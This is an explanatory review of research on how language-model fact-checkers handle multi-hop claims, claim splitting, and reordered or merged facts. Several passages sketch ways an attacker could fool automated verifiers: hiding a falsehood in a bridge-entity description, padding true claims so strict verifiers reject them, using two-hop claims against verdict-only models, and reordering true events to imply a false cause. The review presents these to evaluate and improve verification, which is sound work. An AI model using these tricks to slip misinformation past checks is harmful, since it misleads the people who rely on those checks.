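Vicuna's score rose from 59.6 to 63.9 at four hops when it was given summaries written by Mixtral, and didn't change at two, which almost eliminated its decline between two and four hops. Some of the gain may have come from using a stronger model, but Vicuna with these summaries also beat Mixtral alone, which scored 62.1. Extracting the relevant facts from the text therefore seems to be part of the difficulty.

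Gong and colleagues found that a model shown the whole claim while summarising evidence could slant the summary towards the claim, which is a risk when the claim is false. They gave the model keywords instead. In their full system, which also checked parts of the claim separately, replacing the keywords with the claim lowered Vicuna's four-hop score from 63.4 to 60.5. Discarding the original text lowered it to 60.2, because the summaries had left out details.

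### Lost references and lost details

Longer claims also make it harder to track who or what each phrase refers to. Many of HoVer's three- and four-hop claims span several sentences. The three-hop Carpentier claim, for example, mentions the Ford Fusion in one sentence and says in the next that the driver "drives it", so the model has to connect "it" to the car as well as identify the driver.

A mistake in one connection can affect the next. Jeon and Lee give the example of a claim about a musician who is in Tall Birds and plays percussion for a band formed in Issaquah, Washington. When their system started with the musician, it named the wrong person, which put a false name in its description of the band. When it identified the band first, it got both right. Trying up to five orders instead of one raised the system's score on four-hop claims from 64.3 to 66.6 when the gold documents were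 included, but had almost no effect on two-hop claims. But the system accepts a claim if any order leads to support, so extra attempts also give a false claim more chances to pass.

A verifier can miss a false detail even when it identifies an entity correctly. Zhao and colleagues describe a claim that mentions "a 2017 American black comedy crime film". The evidence identifies the film as *War Dogs*, which came out in 2016. If a system replaces the description with the title, it drops the false year, and the evidence may support the rest of the claim. An attacker could exploit this by putting the falsehood in the description of a bridge entity, which the verifier may use to identify the entity without checking every detail.

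The researchers' own system, ReflectFact, asks GPT-4o-mini to review its intermediate results with the fact-checking task in mind. Removing this review lowered the score by 2.7 points at two hops, 3.1 at three and 3.8 at four, which fits the idea that small errors build up along a chain. The complete system did better than GPT-4o-mini alone at every length, but its score still fell from 83.3 at two hops to 73.7 at four, a slightly larger drop than GPT-4o-mini's.

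Zhao and colleagues also examined 40 errors that ReflectFact made despite having the gold evidence. Thirty-three arose while the model was answering questions about individual parts of the claim, and in about 24 of those it made something up.

### Do reasoning models stop too early or go on too long?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can look for the step where the reasoning goes wrong. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had annotators examine 1,080 answers from six such models. The models answered questions rather than judging claims, and the documents they were given contained the answers.

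The annotators compared each model's path through the documents with the required one. A model could stop early, use a wrong document or relation, or take needless steps. Needless steps were the most common problem, and they did more damage before or between the required steps than after them, when the model had usually worked out the answer.

The smallest Llama model in the study followed a fully correct path on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. Larger models did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, did well up to three hops, but at four hops it took needless early steps in 45% of cases.

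These percentages rest on very few questions. They fit groups of 30, 19 and 11 questions, which add up to the 60 that the study's other figures imply for MuSiQue, the hardest of its three datasets. If those are the group sizes, Claude's 45% means five questions out of 11. The annotators also judged only what the models wrote, which may differ from how the models reached their answers. DeepSeek-R1 got many MuSiQue answers right despite taking a path that the annotators marked as flawed.

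The number of documents a question required was a poor guide to its difficulty. One type of question asks, for example, whether the directors of two films come from the same country. These questions can require four documents, yet the models followed a fully correct path on 94% to 100% of them. The question names both films, so each director can be looked up independently. Another type asks for something the documents never state directly, such as the grandchild of Dambar Shah, when one document names his son and another names the son's son. That example requires only two documents, but even the best models followed a correct path on 50% to 55% of questions of this type. A claim's hop count is therefore a weaker guide to its difficulty than whether one step depends on another and whether the model has to infer the connection.

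### Agents from six laboratories

A more recent audit, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), tested agents built on much stronger models, the flagships from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and Zhipu. The agents used tools to search and read an invented archive of financial documents. A typical task was to decide whether a fund could buy more of an investment. To do this, an agent needed the rules in force on a given date, the relevant clause in them and the fund's current value.

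Each of the six agents attempted all 41 questions three times, and every question needed two to five linked look-ups. The archive held only the documents needed for the answer in the clean condition, and everything in the buried condition. The averages below weight the agents equally, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

| Linked look-ups | Questions | Clean | Buried |
|---|---|---|---|
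| Two | 8 | 100% | 97% (92–100%) |
| Three | 9 | 92% (85–96%) | 80% (70–89%) |
| Four | 17 | 84% (76–90%) | 70% (67–75%) |
| Five | 7 | 66% (55–86%) | 57% (38–71%) |

All six agents answered every two-link question correctly with clean documents, and accuracy was generally lowest at four and five links. Chain length affected accuracy more than clutter did. Going from two links to five lowered accuracy by 34 points with clean documents, while burying the evidence in clutter lowered it by at most 14 points at any one length.

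The figures for five links are uncertain because there were only seven questions, so each one is worth about 14 percentage points. Running each question three times gives 21 answers per agent, but an agent that misunderstands a question will probably do so again. Sánchez also assigned the number of links when designing the questions, and did not prove that an agent needs every link.

Grading errors probably exaggerated the decline. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A more lenient grader would have accepted another 46 answers, spread over 10 questions. In the clean condition, two-link scores were already perfect, so regrading could raise only the scores for longer chains. Sánchez also found that two of the 41 questions were faulty. Without them, the loss from burying the evidence was clearly distinguishable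 from chance for only two of the six agents.

The clean condition is also not quite the same as gold evidence, because the agents still had to find the right passages within the documents. They made between 6 and 13 tool calls per question on average. A wrong answer could therefore come from a missed passage as well as from bad reasoning.

Finally, the audit tests question answering. A verifier gets a proposed answer inside the claim and only has to choose a verdict, so it can be right by luck much more often, but the claim may also mislead it. The audit is good evidence that strong agents in 2026 could handle short chains in this kind of archive and still made mistakes on longer ones, but its percentages are not error rates for fact-checking.

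### Chaining two facts from memory

A verifier may also use facts that its model learned in training. If it answers without writing out any steps, it can fail even when the model has learned every fact it needs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using two older models and questions of two to four hops. When Llama 3 8B could answer every single-fact question correctly, it still failed the combined question in 41% of two-hop cases and 59% of both three- and four-hop cases. GPT-J, a weaker model, failed in 56% of two-hop, 73% of three-hop and 81% of four-hop cases.

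The likely reason is the way a language model passes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. To name the head of state of a person's country, the model must first work out the country and then look up its head of state. If it works out the country too high in the stack, too few layers may remain for the second step.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested where in the model the second step begins. The experiment replaced the model's internal representation of a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a certain person, with the one the model forms when it reads the country's name. Doing this in the early-to-middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% reached when the question named the country. The replacement didn't work in the late layers.

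The problem is worse for facts added by further training, which matters for verifiers that developers update this way. Shi trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on new facts, such as a person's change of citizenship. The models could reproduce these facts almost perfectly, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that required one as an intermediate step, compared with just over half for facts learned earlier. In the middle layers, the representation of the person's country usually still resembled the old country more than the new one. A training method that corrected this representation raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%.

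Researchers disagree about the rest of the mechanism. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model on artificial facts and found that its lower layers identified the bridge entity correctly, but its upper layers had mostly learned to output a fact rather than use it for another look-up. Liu and colleagues found that in larger models the final answer sometimes became detectable before the bridge entity did. They attribute the failures to weak recall of the later facts and weak selection of the answer from what the model has recalled.

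Running the same layers twice helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiment because the second pass could start from the result of the first, but this doesn't work reliably. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a standard looped model answered almost no questions whose bridge entity, the one linking the two facts, hadn't appeared in its two-hop training examples. A modified version learned to answer them, but when the researchers trained it to predict every word, as ordinary language models do, its accuracy rose and then declined, even though it retained both facts.

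Models can still fail when they are given all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences, made up of three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Research models with 8 billion parameters got about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text (a token is a word or part of one) removed most of that advantage.

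A model can avoid much of this difficulty by writing down the bridge entity, because the name becomes part of the text and the second look-up can start from the model's first layer. The agents in Sánchez's audit could do this after each document they read. A cheaper verifier that returns a verdict immediately cannot, so an attacker may be able to defeat it with a two-hop claim that those agents would handle easily.

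## Does splitting a claim into parts make verification reliable?

Splitting a claim turns one hard judgement into several easier ones. It lets the verifier record a bridge entity and lets a reader see which part failed. But the splitter can cut a claim in the wrong place, and every extra part is another chance to make a mistake. On four-hop HoVer claims, splitting has raised one model's score by 9 points and lowered another's by 14.

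### Programs and predicates

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, had a language model turn each claim into a short program of questions and checks. One of their examples says that Canada is the birthplace of both James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar*. Their system, ProgramFC, handles it like this:

1. Check "James Cameron was born in Canada." This is true.
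2. Ask who directed *Interstellar*. The answer is Christopher Nolan.
3. Insert that answer into the next check, "Christopher Nolan was born in Canada." This is false, because Nolan was born in London.
4. Combine the two checks with "and". One is false, so the claim is false.

Codex, an OpenAI coding model, wrote the programs after seeing 20 examples. FLAN-T5 answered the questions and made the checks. The full system ran five different programs for each claim and took a majority vote. The table compares its macro-F1 scores with those of FLAN-T5 judging the whole claim.

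| Method and evidence | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, gold evidence | 73.7 | 65.7 | 58.1 |
| One program, gold evidence | 74.1 | 66.1 | 65.7 |
| Five programs, gold evidence | 75.7 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| Whole claim, own search | 69.0 | 60.2 | 55.4 |
| One program, own search | 69.4 | 60.6 | 59.2 |
| Five programs, own search | 70.3 | 63.4 | 57.7 |

A single program made almost no difference on claims with fewer than four hops, but on four-hop claims it added nearly 8 points with gold evidence. It also improved the search, because once the program has the name "Christopher Nolan", it can look for his page. On four-hop claims, ProgramFC found 37% more of the needed passages than a single search did.

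The programs were also worst at four hops. Pan and colleagues had annotators examine 100 wrong verdicts at each hop count. At two hops, 71% of the programs were correct, so the mistake came from FLAN-T5. At four hops, only 23% were correct, and 57% had the wrong structure. One claim placed a ghost town called Emery near a certain city on the Ohio Turnpike. The program looked up which city was near Emery and then checked whether that city was near the one on the turnpike, which is a different claim.

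*Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang and Shu, 2023) introduces FOLK, which uses logic instead of a program. GPT-3.5 rewrites the claim as predicates joined by "and", where each predicate is a short statement of a relation between things. It then writes a question for each predicate, takes the answer from the top Google result, and decides whether each predicate holds.

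The FOLK paper uses the example claim that Lubabalo Kondlo won silver at the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games, "inaugurated in July 2011 in Beijing". FOLK confirmed the medal, found that the games had begun in December 2011, and rejected the claim. The verdict is right, although the explanation gives the starting date as December 2012.

| Method on HoVer | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
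| GPT-3.5 alone, no search | 57.1 | 45.0 | 55.9 |
| ProgramFC | 71.0 | 51.0 | 52.9 |
| FOLK | 66.3 | 54.8 | 60.4 |

Wang and Shu sampled only 100 claims per dataset, so gaps of a few points mean little. But when they gave GPT-3.5 FOLK's questions and answers without the predicates, it scored 44.6 on four-hop claims using ordinary step-by-step reasoning, compared with 60.4 for FOLK. This 15.8-point gap suggests that the list of predicates helped the model combine the answers as well as find them.

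Both teams warn that the wording of their test claims already shows where to split them. The wording of "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop" doesn't show this, so a verifier has to infer that it needs two dates and a comparison. Codex struggled to write correct programs for claims like this. Splitting also slows verification, and ProgramFC took four to five times as long as FLAN-T5 alone.

### Requiring every part to pass

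When parts are joined by "and", both systems accept the claim only if every part passes. Small error rates then add up quickly. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects a share *a* of true parts and detects a share *d* of false ones, and its errors on different parts are independent. For a claim with *n* parts:

- true claims rejected = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ
- claims with one false part rejected = 1 − (1 − d) × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹

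With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, the results are:

| Parts | True claims rejected | Claims with one false part rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 3 | 14% | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 87% |
| 23 | 69% | 94% |

A verifier that accepts 95% of true parts rejects 40% of true ten-part claims. To reject only 5% of those claims, it could wrongly reject only about one true part in 200.

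The 87% in the last column also overstates the verifier's reliability. The verifier finds the false part in 80% of cases. In another 7%, it misses the false part but wrongly rejects a true one, so it gets the right verdict but would point a reader to the wrong detail. If half of all ten-part claims were true and the rest each had one false part, nearly a third of the verifier's rejections would be mistakes.

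Real errors are not independent. If the search misses a page that several parts rely on, those parts fail together, and more of the other true claims have no errors. The percentages would be lower but would still rise with the number of parts.

Under the strict rule, padding a claim with extra truths makes rejection more likely, so it no longer protects a falsehood as it does when a verifier averages over the parts. An attacker could instead pad a true statement to get it rejected, for example to discredit an accurate report.

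### A test on 399 rumours

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of splitting on real claims. The test used 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. GPT-3.5 split them into 1,169 parts, and people checked the results. Annotators then used news articles from within two days of each event to label each part True, False or Unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label.

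Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, then labelled each rumour True or False. The team varied what the model received with the claim. "Matched" means each part came with its own marked sentences, and "repeated" means the whole body of evidence appeared again after every part.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct labels, repeated evidence | 0.587 |
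| Parts with correct labels, matched evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without labels, repeated evidence | 0.581 |
| Parts without labels, matched evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with predicted labels, repeated evidence | 0.434 |
| Parts with predicted labels, matched evidence | 0.596 |

Splitting clearly improved the score, by about 6 points, only when people had supplied both the labels and the matching evidence. A verifier in real use has neither, so it has to predict the labels. If it also repeats the same evidence for every part, the score falls to about 0.43, far below the model's score on the whole claim.

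The wrong labels seem to have caused most of that damage. With repeated evidence and no labels, the model scored 0.581. Matched evidence appears to have protected the model from wrong labels, perhaps because a short, relevant passage makes it easier for the model to override them. Prompt length may also have mattered, since the repeated-evidence prompts could run to 40,960 tokens and the matched ones to 16,384. The team cut off anything longer.

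The two scores with predicted labels probably rest on few claims, because they appear to come from a held-out test set whose published percentages imply only about 55 rumours labelled True or False. Still, the 16-point gap between matched and repeated evidence is large compared with the roughly 4-point variation between runs.

Qwen's predicted labels were poor. It caught 31% of the false parts, and 28% of the parts it called false were actually false. These rates are consistent with Qwen catching 16 of 51 false parts and wrongly flagging 42 others, but the paper's summary of the dataset implies far fewer than 51 false parts.

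On these numbers, the strict rule would have worked badly. If the model wrongly flagged 42 of the other 189 parts, its false-alarm rate was about 22%. For a three-part rumour, roughly the average length, the formulas above give a 58% chance of rejection if one part is false and 53% if none is, so the verdict would be almost no evidence of whether the rumour is true.

Akhter and colleagues prompted the model to weigh the parts by importance instead of applying the strict rule, and their labels follow the same idea. One rumour said that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France. The evidence gives 144 passengers and six crew, so annotators marked the number false, but the rumour as a whole is labelled True. That label is reasonable for an early news report, since the crash matters more than a small error in the count. But the same tolerance would help someone hide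 a false detail, and a verifier that caught the error and applied the strict rule would be marked wrong.

This may be one reason correct labels for every part raised the score only to 0.627. The team also left out rumours labelled Unverified, almost a third of the total, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting helps a verifier decide when to abstain.

A second labelling system, a neural network trained on the articles and Twitter threads, marked 35% of parts Unverified and caught only 4% of the false ones. The final scores were still close to those with Qwen's labels, and the network's labels gave 0.584 with matched evidence. Akhter and colleagues conclude that abstaining does less harm than a confident wrong answer. That is plausible, but the 0.584 varied by 12 points between runs, and a system that catches so few false parts can't be relied on to find a falsehood hidden in a compound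 claim.

On two other datasets, the team could test only parts without labels, with repeated evidence. Splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688 on 1,181 claims from many fields, and from 0.737 to 0.725 on 163 claims about COVID-19, though the second drop could be due to chance.

### Bad cuts and the wrong size

Some of these losses occur when the claim is split. In the Kondlo example, FOLK's predicate includes his silver medal but not the tournament, so a silver medal from any tournament would satisfy it. FOLK's next question happened to restore the tournament, but a verifier that checked only the predicate could have confirmed a false claim.

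A splitter can also drop the connection between two parts. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a company that "acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare". If the parts mention the acquisitions and the expansion separately, the verifier doesn't check whether the acquisitions were part of the expansion. Their system, VeriTrail, uses the parts to look for evidence but gives its verdict on the whole claim. *DeepFact* (2026), which covers long research reports written by AI, judges whole sentences to limit the noise from bad splits, though one contradicted part still decides the label.

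Other splits add unnecessary parts. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, asked GPT-4o to split the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches. One of the parts was "Cristiano Ronaldo has a team." Under the strict rule, an obvious truth like this can't help a claim pass, but the verifier might still wrongly reject that part.

Magomere and colleagues compared splitters that produce very different numbers of parts. The table shows averages over six test settings, which range from single sentences to long chatbot answers.

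| Splitter | Average number of parts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's instructions | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore's instructions | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained model | 8.1 | 71.8 |

Moderate splitting worked best, though the comparison is imperfect because DyDecomp used a different verifier. FActScore's instructions produced many overlapping parts and some trivial ones, such as a statement that a certain date is a date. DyDecomp barely split anything. On long answers from Microsoft's chatbot, it accepted 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues' model caught 50% of the unsupported answers but accepted only 61% of the supported ones, so overall it did not do much better than guessing.

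Their model finds the checkable content, replaces pronouns and other vague references, and notes any relations between facts before it splits the sentence. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did slightly better than a 405-billion-parameter model given only the instructions. The team did not test their model on multi-hop claims, where a lost reference would probably do the most harm.

DyDecomp was an attempt to fit the parts to the verifier. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured the size of a part by the number of facts in it:

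atomicity = log₂(number of facts)

A part with one fact has an atomicity of 0, and a part with four facts has an atomicity of 2. Each verifier was most confident with parts of a different size. With the same kind of search, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was most confident with single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident with four at a time. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a program to decide, step by step, whether to cut a part in two, rewarding it whenever the cut made the verifier more confident.

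More confidence did not always mean more accuracy. On claims from Perplexity's assistant, accuracy rose by an average of 12 points. Lu and colleagues call the change on ChatGPT's claims negligible, but their detailed results include a large drop on four-fact claims. The verifier with search was right on 65% of these, compared with 81% to 89% with the other splitters, even though it was more confident than with any of them.

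The strict rule probably explains both results. On four-fact claims, several of the other splitters have identical accuracy, 83.5% for ChatGPT's claims and 39.2% for Perplexity's. A verifier that rejected every claim would get these scores if those were the shares of false claims in the two sets. DyDecomp splits claims into fewer parts, so it causes fewer rejections. This raises accuracy when most claims are true and lowers it when most are false, which also fits the 8% that Magomere and colleagues found.

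Accuracy alone does not show this trade-off, so *EAVer* (2026) reports a false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that the verifier labels as supported. Its system groups related parts rather than checking every part in isolation, searches only when its confidence is low, and keeps the evidence for later parts. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets formal limits on how finely a system may split a claim. *DecomposeRL* trains a model to ask useful questions about a claim, and part of the reward depends on whether another model can reach the correct verdict from the answers alone.

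### Do stronger models still need the split?

One reason to split a claim is that verifiers may otherwise overlook some of its parts. *When Verification Fails* (2026) used claims whose most prominent condition is supported while a less prominent one is contradicted. Models of different families and sizes all did worse on these than on claims with a single false condition. The paper takes this as a sign that the models check the main point and accept the rest. Some of the claims also require combining several pieces of evidence, which could explain part of the drop, but a list of parts would at least make the verifier consider the neglected condition.

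Splitting can also make up for a weak model. With ProgramFC's programs, an 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5 did about as well on four-hop claims as an 11-billion-parameter version that judged each claim whole. *SUCEA* (2025) improved both search and accuracy on FoolMeTwice, a set of claims that players of a game wrote to mislead one another. Its system splits a claim, makes each part understandable by itself, and rewords the parts using evidence it has already found. It still fails when it splits a claim into the wrong parts.

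Zheng and Lee make the opposite case. They noticed that GPT-4o, when asked to reason step by step, already goes through the key facts in a claim one at a time. A separate splitting stage then adds errors and extra calls to the model. They tested this on HoVer with gold evidence:

| Verifier | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B, whole claim | 82.6 | 71.7 | 67.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B, split claim | 78.4 | 61.7 | 53.1 |
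| GPT-4o, whole claim | 79.5 | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| o1-preview, whole claim | 83.3 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| Zheng and Lee's 8B model, whole claim | 86.0 | 83.9 | 83.0 |

MiniCheck-7B is a small model built to check statements against a source. Splitting claims into parts lowered its score by 4 points on two-hop claims and 14 points on four-hop claims. Without splitting, o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored less than 4 points lower on four-hop claims than on two-hop claims. Zheng and Lee's own model did better still, but it had trained on about 18,000 HoVer claims.

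The most likely reason splitting helps FLAN-T5 at four hops but hurts MiniCheck is that the claims were split differently. ProgramFC carries the answer to one question into the next check. Zheng and Lee used FActScore's instructions, which produce a flat list of facts to check separately. Splitting a HoVer claim this way can produce a part about "the driver" that doesn't identify the driver. Their result is good evidence against flat splitting of multi-hop claims, but weaker evidence against splitting in general, because the study didn't run o1-preview with a program like ProgramFC's.

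Providing gold evidence also removes one of the main reasons to split a claim, which is to decide what to search for. Zheng and Lee acknowledge that their model's reasoning does not help with retrieval. An agent that chooses its own searches can work without a separate splitting stage, but it still has to break the claim down at some point.

Longer reasoning can also introduce errors. Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, describe "reasoning drift", in which a model starts with correct reasoning and then abandons it. Drift is most pronounced in claims with several aspects and varied evidence, and they estimate that it affects about 34% of claims in QuanTemp, a dataset of real claims involving numbers. In one example, a model had evidence confirming a sum in Kenyan shillings, but changed its verdict after mistaking the equivalent sum in dollars for a contradiction.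 Sampling several lines of reasoning and training another model to pick the best one improved results by 18.8%. The verifiers in that experiment were small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, so the strongest models of late 2026 may drift much less.

These results favour splitting claims for small verifiers and for planning a search, provided that each step can use the previous answer. A strong reasoning model that already has the evidence probably gains little accuracy from a separate splitting stage, but the list of parts may still help readers see which detail is wrong.

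### Can an attacker target the splitter?

No published attack appears to target the splitting step specifically. The survey by Liu and colleagues sorts attacks by the stages of a simpler pipeline, which finds claims worth checking, retrieves evidence, gives a verdict and writes a justification. Ou and colleagues name two targets, the wording of the claim and the evidence, and concentrate on wording because an attacker can change it without controlling any sources.

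Attacks on wording can still affect the splitter, since it processes the claim first. The irrelevant facts that Ou and colleagues added would create extra parts to check, and double negatives could make it harder to split a sentence correctly. Their experiments don't isolate these effects, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from bad splits.

The errors that splitters make without an attacker show where they are weak. A claim with many details can cause false alarms, a vague reference can leave a part with no clear subject, and a false connection between two facts can disappear when the splitter separates them. A test for such attacks would run the same verifier on the same claims twice, once with its own split and once with a split made by a person. If only the human split led to the correct verdict, the error came from the splitter.

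## Can every part be true and the whole still be false?

True parts don't guarantee a true claim. Take an invented example: "The mayor sold her shares in the factory after learning that it would close." A splitter might turn this into two parts:

- The mayor sold her shares in the factory.
- The mayor learned that the factory would close.

Suppose she sold the shares in March and learned of the closure in June. Both parts are true, so a verifier that requires every part to pass returns Supported. The claim is still false, and the unfounded accusation in it depends on the word "after", which appears in neither part.

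### What a sentence adds to its parts

A compound claim can also add an order of events or a cause that its parts don't state. "The mayor resigned because the factory closed" can be false even if she resigned the day after it closed. *Beware of deception* (2023) includes a real television advertisement claiming that the Florida politician Rick Scott "cut education to pay for" corporate tax breaks. PolitiFact rated it half true and called the causal link "murkier than the ad lets on".

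A text can also imply that two descriptions fit the same person. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* describes a biography of "Dick Hanley", written by an open model from 2023, in which he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer, and the death date to a man of the same name in American football. Wikipedia supports every fact about one Dick Hanley or the other, so the biography's FActScore was 100%. Checked singly, the facts show only that somebody fits each description. The biography says that one man fits them all, which is a stronger statement. (The claim about Christian Bale's 2010 film needed a film-by-film check for the same reason.)

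The paper's fix, D-FActScore, groups facts that a reader without prior knowledge would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches the group and checks the whole group against that page. For a biography of John Hemming that blended three men, the score fell from 100% to 71%, which is still too high because the person it describes never existed.

An implied contrast does not make a compound claim false when both parts are true. eCampusOntario's *10.5 Pragmatics and the Cooperative Principle* explains that "but" and "and" make a sentence true under the same conditions, although "but" also implies a contrast. "The mayor is rich but honest" is therefore true if she is both. A verifier could flag the implied contrast between wealth and honesty, but it should not label the claim Refuted on that basis.

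### True events in a false order

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) lists "discourse link error" among the errors found in automatic summaries. The term covers wrong time order and wrong links between statements. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a large test of this problem, called MontageLie, in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*.

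They started with 1,303 long texts, either television transcripts or literary works, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, split each summary into events in chronological order. A program shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new summary by adding them one at a time, following instructions to treat each event as happening after the ones already in the text. In the paper's short example, Mike hits Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes to the movies with John. The reordered version puts the movies first, so the outing looks like the reason Mike hit Amy.

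The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events change places:

shuffle degree = reversed pairs ÷ all pairs

Suppose the mayor's story has four events:

1. She sold her shares.
2. She learned that the factory would close.
3. The factory closed.
4. She resigned.

Four events make six pairs. Telling them in the order 2, 1, 3, 4 reverses one pair, for a shuffle degree of 17%. The order 3, 4, 1, 2 reverses four pairs (67%), and telling the story backwards reverses all six.

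MontageLie has four difficulty levels, from "easy", with 80% to 90% of pairs reversed, to "extreme", with 5% to 15%. Reversing fewer pairs makes a lie harder to spot but not necessarily less harmful. The order 2, 1, 3, 4 reverses only one pair, but that swap implies that the mayor traded on inside knowledge. In a story with 20 events, the same swap would reverse only one of 190 pairs.

Each judge received the source text and scored how well a summary matched it. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a judge scores a correct summary above a reordered one, with ties counted as half. A judge that can't tell them apart gets 50%.

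| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 32B, whole text | 65.8% | 65.8% | 63.1% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole text | 61.1% | 60.9% | 58.4% | 54.4% | 58.7% |
| AlignScore, single sentences | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini, single facts | 50.9% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 50.5% |

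GPT-4o-mini scored 14 points higher when it judged the whole text than when it judged each fact separately. FActScore's result is almost unavoidable, since both summaries contain the same facts and the metric never compares one fact with another.

The whole-text scores aren't good either, and some of the margin over 50% may have nothing to do with order. ROUGE-1, which only counts shared words, averaged 54%, so the correct and reordered summaries must also differ in wording. The trend across levels is better evidence of whether a metric is sensitive to order. GPT-4o-mini's score falls by 10 points as the reordering gets subtler, which suggests that it is. AlignScore's score barely changes, so its 57% probably reflects something other than order.

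Zheng and colleagues also rewrote the summaries with devices such as flashbacks, which change the order in which events are told but not the order in which they happened. The judges' scores hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues count this as robustness, but a judge that ignored order completely would also pass the test.

### Checking the order as well as the facts

The paper's proposed repair, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions, which don't depend on time. It works like this:

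1. Split the text into events and descriptions, and check each against the source.
2. List the supported events in the order that the text gives them, and again in the order that the source gives them.
3. Compute an order score, which is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists.
4. Multiply the share of supported events by the order score. Average the result with the share of supported descriptions, weighting each by its number of facts.

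The paper adds one description to the reordered story about Amy, that she is beautiful. All four facts (three events and one description) are true, but two of the three pairs of events are reversed, so the order score is ⅓. The DoveScore is ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = 0.5, whereas FActScore would give 1.

With GPT-4o-mini, DoveScore averaged 65.3% on MontageLie, nearly 15 points above FActScore with the same model. But it was only one point above asking GPT-4o-mini about the whole text, and slightly worse at the extreme level. Its main advantage may be that a reader can see from the two lists which events have moved.

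DoveScore is still an average, so padding can inflate it. The mayor's story with one swapped pair scores 0.83. Adding six true descriptions, such as what the factory made and where it stood, would raise that to 0.93.

It also checks no relation except order. A text with the right order can score 1 even if it states a made-up cause or merges two people with the same name who both appear in the source. The splitting method of Magomere and colleagues, which identifies relations before splitting the claim, also covers cause, comparison, attribution and membership. If the splitter keeps "she sold the shares after learning of the closure" as a separate part, the ordinary rule that every part must pass works again.

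Even if a relation is kept when a claim is split, it still needs evidence. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) describes a method that extracts causal relations from both the claim and the evidence, distinguishing between causing, preventing, enabling and intending. If the claim says that daily exercise causes muscle fatigue and the evidence says that exercise prevents it, the method's rules count this as a contradiction. An invented cause is harder to refute, because sources rarely deny a connection that nobody had suggested. The correct verdict may then be Not Enough Info, even though every event in the claim is well documented.

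### Do stronger models notice?

The judge models in MontageLie were small or are now old, and nobody appears to have published MontageLie results for the strongest models of late 2026. Results on related tests are mixed.

Models that reason before answering are now much better at putting events in chronological order. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested models on historical events after confirming that the models could recall the dates. GPT-4.1 put five events in exactly the right order 45% of the time, and ten events 10% of the time. GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort made no mistakes at any list length tested.

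DoveScore needs a different skill, because it must often put a story's events in order without dates. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-6-Luna, to relate every pair of events in 360 narratives, using 13 relations such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". The best, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was right on 75% of the pairs it answered, while always answering "before" would have been right on 59% of them. Its accuracy fell from 82% on passages with up to 15 events to 69% on those with more than 40. Flashbacks were the hardest, and a sorter that misreads one would lower the score of an accurate text.

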